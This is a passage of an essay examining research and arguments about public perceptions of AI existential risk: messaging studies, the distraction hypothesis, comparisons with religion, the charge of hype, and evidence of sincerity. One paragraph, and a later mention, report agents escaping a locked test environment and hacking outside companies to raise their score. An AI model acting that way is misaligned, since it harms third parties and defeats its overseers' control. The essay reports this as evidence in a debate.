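Longer texts seem to have more influence. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave American adults excerpts from three published articles and questioned them before and after reading. The analysis covers 815 people who passed a reading test. Most of them read neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems, in either more or less human-like wording. For example, some read that nobody fully understands how the models "think", and others that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. A separate group of 97 read articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI, including a passage that compared the power of AI to that of nuclear weapons.

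After the warnings, readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI safe. Hou and colleagues found that the data on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they had not. For safety testing, this ratio, called a Bayes factor, was 37.

The first result is more reliable than the apparent change on safety testing, because the study asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, and these could account for part of that change. The study also had no comparison group that answered both surveys without reading anything. It remained unclear whether the warnings made people more afraid of losing control of AI, which is the fear Musk expressed with his demon image.

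Human-like wording made no substantial difference. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, 12 of 13 measures favored the conclusion that the wording had no effect, and the other was inconclusive. The wording was much milder than calling an AI system a demon or a god, so these results are weak evidence about the effects of those images.

In-person events have also changed some minds. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed attendees of a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then asked him common questions and raised common counterarguments. Attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely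 unimpeded.

Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) gave the same answer twice. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. The study had no control group, its audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the speaker was a co-author. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with him. The results are therefore weak evidence about the general public, though they fit the idea that newcomers are easier to persuade.

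None of these studies isolates the effect of the words "demon" or "god". To do that, researchers would give two groups the same warning but mention a demon in only one group's version. Organizations have tested other comparisons. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), for example, describes interviews in which people responded to descriptions of AI as an amplifier, a telescope or a rigged game. Those comparisons were meant to explain how AI reproduces bias, not to warn about extinction.

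### Extinction compared with jobs and children

A message can change opinions without making anyone act, so Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* which messages would make people most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. They work in campaigning and communication, and want the public to demand rules for AI. Their 18 messages covered six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

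Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. According to the paper's summary, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate an AI takeover to their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them. It also tested only three messages per theme, so a single message could greatly affect a theme's score. One message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health theme's score, which would otherwise have been about average.

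The method also measures only the relative strength of the messages, not how many people each would move to act. A message about extinction could persuade many people to sign a petition and still come last if the other messages persuaded more. The comparison is still useful to a campaigner with room for only one message. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that AI could cause human extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want warnings about it to fail, though they had an interest in showing that a different campaign would work.

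### The distraction hypothesis

Some critics object to talk of extinction because they think it draws concern away from harms AI already does, such as bias, misinformation and job loss. This claim is called the distraction hypothesis. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. It described narratives about existential risk as fearmongering and contrasted them with serious discussion of "actual risks". An article in *Scientific American* similarly accused company research reports of directing regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios.

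Legislators have limited time, so an hour spent on extinction could replace an hour on biased hiring software. It could also replace an hour on something unrelated to AI, or lead them to ask what else the technology might do. Whether warnings about extinction distract from other AI harms is therefore an empirical question. It is separate from whether the danger is real, since a true warning can also distract people. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) nevertheless lists distraction among three common arguments for rejecting the concern.

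In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) replied to *Nature* with a principle of risk management. The more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. An emergency room, for instance, accepts many false alarms so that it misses as few heart attacks as possible.

Price took the accident rate of commercial aviation, by his rough count one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the risk to the whole species that would be acceptable from AI. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5%. Nobody can check that estimate against a record of past cases, as one can with flights, but it would have to be more than 500,000 times too high for the actual risk to fall below Price's limit.

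Price considered the objection that his principle would let anyone block any activity by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome. He agreed that this would be a problem for tiny probabilities, but pointed out that experts give much higher ones for AI. His answer depends on those estimates deserving some trust, but if they do, he has a good case against *Nature*'s dismissal. The principle does not settle how to divide a budget between preventing extinction and reducing bias, though, and Price wanted a joint approach to both.

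Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the most direct test of the distraction hypothesis in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Their three experiments had 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States.

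Participants saw five headlines with opening paragraphs about existential risk, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how significant their impact would be.

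If the distraction hypothesis is right, people who read about extinction should rate immediate harms lower. The table shows how much the existential risk headlines changed the average ratings. The adjusted p-value corrects for the researchers testing many hypotheses, and a value below .05 conventionally counts as significant.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
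| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below .01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | .01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | .25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below .01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | .22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | .56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | .37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | .71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | .051 |
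| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | .67 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing existential harm. Only one of the seven estimates of their effect on views of immediate harms is negative, and the only statistically significant estimate is a rise in the first experiment. The negative estimate, from the second experiment, is a fall of 0.42 points in the rated impact of immediate harms. The distraction hypothesis predicts such a fall, and this one only just missed significance. But there was a slight rise in the third experiment, which had more participants and had each of them rate every statement instead of one. The fall was therefore probably due to chance, although the third experiment did not repeat the second exactly and included no British participants.

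The article's title is more definite than its results. Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction, which is weaker than saying that none occurs. Their ratings also let participants give both extinction and bias the highest score, whereas limited attention forces people to choose. The first two experiments included rankings, which come closer to that situation, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the ratings.

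In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. Extinction messages also ranked low in the study by Trippenbach and colleagues, so a few headlines about existential risk probably wouldn't make the public stop thinking about jobs or misinformation. Years of such headlines might have a different effect, but a single-session experiment can't detect it.

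The warnings could also distract officials and funders without changing public opinion, and the critics were worried about regulators in particular. In the autumn of 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and work as well as the dangers of the most powerful models, but the summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park days later concentrated on the most advanced systems and their catastrophic risks. We can't tell from either event what officials would have done without the warnings. To find out, researchers would have to trace how legislators' hearings and funders' grants changed as talk of extinction increased, and separate that influence from the effect of ChatGPT's release, which drew attention to every kind of AI risk at about the same time.

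## Is talk of AI risk religion or hype?

Two further criticisms concern the people who warn about AI. One is that they are believers whose fear is an old religious story in technical language. The other is that they are selling something, since a product that could end the world must be very powerful. These criticisms fit together badly because only the first implies that the people giving the warnings mean what they say. Either criticism could be true of someone whose warning is correct.

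### Religious patterns in AI

In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Geraci (2008) identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief in popular science writing on robotics and AI. The writers feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect human beings to be transformed so that they can live there in purified bodies. They claim the authority of science for these hopes.

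Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, restates the promises that technology will repair a broken world, extend the life of the body and free the mind from matter. Thelot's examples include the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who both expected people to move their minds into machines.

Geraci's pattern therefore fits optimists best. A warning of extinction, by itself, lacks the last two elements, because nobody would be left to enjoy the new world. But many people who warn of extinction also expect wonderful things from an AI that stays under control, so their view fits the pattern more closely.

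In *Blessed by the algorithm*, the anthropologist Beth Singler (2020) looked for religious ideas about AI among ordinary internet users. Singler collected 181 tweets containing the phrase "blessed by the algorithm", posted between September 2014 and October 2019. Most were about everyday luck, such as a video that found viewers or a playlist that suited its listener. The most popular came from a Twitter executive, Keith Coleman, who had overheard a Lyft driver use the phrase after a good day. Only 26 of the tweets had specifically religious content, such as altars or prayer. "Cursed by the algorithm" appeared just seven times in the same period.

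The sample is small, and the tweets concern systems that recommend videos or assign taxi rides, not superintelligence. But they show people using religious language when a system they can't inspect affects their income. Singler argues that even such jokes can help new religious movements seem legitimate. One such movement is the Turing Church, whose co-founder Giulio Prisco hopes that people will build gods and use technology to resurrect the dead.

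She also warns against the common explanation that people who have stopped believing in God fill the gap with AI. This explanation can assume that religion fades as technology advances, which scholars dispute. It can also reduce religion to a need, almost a pathology, and ignore desire, culture, aesthetics and the way ideas spread online. A critic relies on this explanation when telling worried researchers that they are only filling a gap left by religion.

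Singler disagrees with the scholar Randall Reed about what the likeness means. Reed thought it understandable that people describe AI as god-like, and added that a superintelligence might really acquire god-like power. Singler replied that such scenarios are largely products of apocalyptic cultures. Both could be right. The history of an idea may explain why people find it easy to believe, but finding out whether it is true would require studying AI systems.

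### From likeness to rebuttal

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, used the resemblance to religion to attack people who fear AI. He copied Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation after which everything will be different, and inserted AI terms in brackets. He concluded that these people have "all the hallmarks of a millenarian apocalypse cult" and that their beliefs should not determine the law.

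As a rebuttal of the danger itself, the argument would run like this:

1. Apocalyptic movements predict that an upheaval will soon end or transform the world.
2. Their predictions have failed every time.
3. People who warn about AI are making a prediction of the same kind.
4. Therefore, AI will not cause such an upheaval.

Andreessen states the first and third steps and leaves the reader to infer the second. The third step is weaker than he suggests, because the "purified world" that follows the disaster in his version of the definition is a world with AI bans, and a ban would mostly keep the world as it is. His own essay fits Geraci's pattern better. In it, he promises every child a tutor with "the machine version of infinite love", foresees a material utopia and calls developing AI a moral obligation. His forecast would therefore also be false if taking a religious form were enough to make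 a forecast false.

Religious prophecies of the end of the world have all failed so far, but nobody could have recorded a success, because a correct prediction of human extinction would leave no one to record it. The record of failures is therefore better evidence about the people who make such predictions than about how dangerous the world is.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if readers accept all three premises. Suppose someone judges only by failed prophecies and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. Then evidence appears that is 50 times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. The estimate should now rise to about 5%. A poor record justifies a low starting estimate, but not ignoring the evidence that comes later. H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) follows the full apocalyptic plot, in which atomic bombs destroy the great cities and a world government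 then brings peace. That peace never came, but the United States did drop atomic bombs on two cities in 1945.

The likeness to religion does justify suspicion of confident forecasts. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) is suspicious because people are so excited about AGI yet define it as anything from human-level ability to a new form of superintelligent life. A forecast about something so loosely defined can be made to fit almost any outcome. Close-knit groups may also reward conviction over accuracy. Andreessen was right to ask what would falsify the warnings and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near.

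Andreessen also argued that AI has no goals because it isn't alive. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, complained that calling people a cult does not answer whether AI will kill everyone, although he saw no plausible way that it could. The complaint is a little unfair, since the argument about goals does address that question. But the argument is weak, because a chess program isn't alive either and it still plays to win. Tests in 2026 recorded harmful conduct by real models, including OpenAI agents that escaped a locked test environment and hacked outside companies to improve their score, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Such conduct is far less serious than extinction, but it is hard to dismiss the recorded incidents as myth.

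In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned against thinking about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way". He thought some of the least sensible voices had become prominent in 2023 and 2024, using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanding extreme measures that the evidence did not support. A backlash followed, and by 2026 many political decisions focused on AI's opportunities instead. In a footnote, he added that prophecies of salvation are unhelpful for much the same reasons as prophecies of doom.

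Amodei rejected the claim that training will inevitably make AI seek power, which he thought rested on a vague argument with hidden assumptions. But he still saw a real risk that some models would develop destructive behavior for one reason or another.

He sometimes uses the kind of language he criticizes. He calls the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage", names a section after a line spoken by HAL, and promises a "hugely better world on the other side". The essay differs from prophecy mainly in that he lists ways he could be wrong, including that AI may advance much more slowly than he expects.

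In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Amodei was attacking people who speak too plainly or sound too weird in order to look like the sensible middle. His complaint about the label is fair, since a claim can sound strange and be true. Amodei's stronger point is about evidence for extreme measures, and it would hold even if people asked for them soberly. It is only Amodei's impression that religious language caused the backlash.

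### Speakers who mean it religiously

Some people mean the religious words literally. The Pope's 2026 encyclical on AI used the Tower of Babel, the biblical story of people who try to build a tower to heaven, to warn against sacrificing human dignity for efficiency. *Pope's encyclical injects religion into AI debate* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes the encyclical alongside Father Paolo Benanti, a priest who advised the Pope on the text. Benanti wrote that "a new priesthood has emerged in Silicon Valley", making the same accusation of religion against the people building AI that Andreessen had made against those worried about it.

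American Christian media have directly connected AI with the end times. CBN News' *Tech Chaos and the End Times* (2026) featured the combat veteran and author Ben Peterson, who, after a series of technical outages, warned against depending too heavily on AI. The New Testament scholar N. T. Wright, by contrast, called speculation about the Antichrist a "very American" concern, though he urged Christians not to surrender their God-given responsibility to AI, according to The Christian Post's *NT Wright warns of AI dangers* (2026).

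Religious people can also warn about AI without invoking prophecy. Patheos' *AI and Public Theology* quotes a statement by people of faith who want powerful AI tools that cure diseases, but not autonomous machines "that nobody knows how to control". The signatories' faith may explain why they care about the problem, but secular researchers make the same claim about control.

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, used apocalyptic imagery against people who want to restrain technology. The headline of Baptist News Global's *Antichrist or Armageddon?* names the two dangers he weighed in a lecture series in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025. Armageddon stands for a catastrophe such as nuclear war or runaway AI. The Antichrist, in Christian tradition a false savior who gains power before the end of the world, stands for a global tyranny that wins support by promising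 to prevent Armageddon. Thiel suggested that a modern Antichrist would want to stop science, and gave Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples of the type.

Musk's demon imagery presents the people who build AI as the danger, while Thiel's Antichrist imagery presents those who offer protection from it as the danger. Thiel's version contains a serious political objection, which is that an authority strong enough to stop AI research everywhere might abuse that power and be hard to remove. Anyone who proposes an international agency, as Hogarth did, should explain how to prevent this. But the objection can be made without the Antichrist, and the image makes it harder to discuss. Because a false savior looks benevolent, someone who thinks in these terms can find a proposal for oversight more sinister the more reasonable it sounds.

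### The charge of hype

In a 2023 Scientific American article that accused companies of misdirecting regulators, Alex Hanna, research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender argued that warnings about AI wiping out humanity are hype. Someone who believes such a warning about a company's software must first believe that the software is, or soon will be, extraordinarily capable, and that belief also appeals to investors and customers. They argued that the company meanwhile gets less attention for wrongful arrests, wage theft and the poorly paid workers who label its data.

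Hanna and Bender cited a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. They stressed that hundreds of industry leaders had signed it. But many signatories were academics, so marketing can't fully explain the statement.

They also compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers to questions, and denied that the models could reason. If that were right, a warning about their power would be false advertising. But that view now looks wrong, because Amodei reported in January 2026 that AI was writing much of Anthropic's code, and models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The rest of the argument still holds, because a company can also profit from true statements about its product.

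James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, extended the argument from sales to power in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (*Noema* magazine, December 2025). He wrote that the makers of AI pose as humanity's "reluctant guardians". In his account, they seem indispensable because they warn of extinction, use the race to build AGI to justify unlimited spending, and avoid democratic oversight by claiming a unique responsibility. God-like descriptions of AI help them avoid that oversight because ordinary people do not expect to vote on what a god does.

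O'Sullivan's main example is the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, offered to hire them. Altman then returned. O'Sullivan takes this to show that companies drop the talk of saving humanity when it threatens profit. The episode is good evidence that the board could not control the company, but weaker evidence about what the employees believed, since they might have feared AI and still thought the dismissal was a mistake.

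O'Sullivan also objects to executives presenting AGI as inevitable. Amodei, for example, wrote that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor. O'Sullivan points out that researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades since the mid-twentieth century, a timeline that attracts money while postponing accountability. But the missed dates are weak evidence about the next forecast, because the systems have changed so much.

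O'Sullivan's own history of the idea makes it hard to see the danger as a corporate invention. He traces it through the mathematicians John von Neumann and I. J. Good to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who developed it before companies had chatbots to sell. This doesn't show that companies were honest when they adopted the argument, and the science writer Adam Becker thinks honesty makes little difference. Religion News Service quotes him as writing that people who predict destruction "serve the same interests" as those who predict that superintelligence will solve everything.

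O'Sullivan and Andreessen both think companies gain from fear of AI, but O'Sullivan thinks the warnings protect companies from regulation, while Andreessen thinks they bring regulation that the companies want. Andreessen borrowed an economists' model based on Prohibition, in which sincere Baptists campaigned against alcohol and bootleggers grew rich because legal sales had ended. He casts worried researchers as the Baptists and AI executives who want rules that keep out start-ups and open-source competitors as the bootleggers. If resisting rules and requesting them both count as proof of greed, a company's position on regulation can't by itself reveal its motives.

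### Telling sincerity from salesmanship

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. By the following day, more than 1,200 people had signed, some of them senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) later gave the total as 1,324 and named OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. OpenAI responded that the world might at some point need to pace the development of the most advanced models (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

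A slowdown could cost these employees money, so the letter is some evidence against the view that fear of AI is only advertising. But the signatories asked only for the ability to slow down, and signing alongside a thousand others carries little risk. The evidence would be stronger if they supported a particular limit that their own employer was about to reach.

Companies have also called for rules that would bind them. Amodei wrote in January that voluntary measures would not be enough, and in November 2026 he outlined legislation that would let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. This does happen, and Andreessen cites the banking reform of 2010, after which the largest American banks grew even larger.

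Whether a rule amounts to capture depends on its details. An expensive safety test that every developer must pass favors large companies, because they can spread the cost over more customers. The two state laws that Amodei discusses, SB 53 and RAISE, don't apply to companies with annual revenue under $500 million, so they don't burden small start-ups in this way. A power to block training is harder to judge, because it could stop the leading company first or protect that company's lead by stopping everyone trying to catch up.

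The best evidence that a speaker is sincere is a sacrifice that doesn't also help the business. Altman said the escape of OpenAI's agents had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios. The pause was costly, but a company that has just let its software break into other firms has commercial reasons to stop and fix the problem. Delaying a finished, profitable model while rivals released theirs would be better evidence.

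Private records would also help. If executives warned the public about extinction but dismissed it in internal messages, that would suggest salesmanship, while consistent statements would suggest sincerity. Questioning the heads of laboratories under oath, as Hogarth proposes, could help show which is true. It also matters whether speakers keep warning when it becomes unpopular. Amodei says that Anthropic has done so, which outsiders could check against its lobbying.

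Sincerity is sometimes easier to judge in individuals than in companies. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, though he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let departing employees keep their shares. His refusal is hard to explain as an attempt to sell OpenAI's products.
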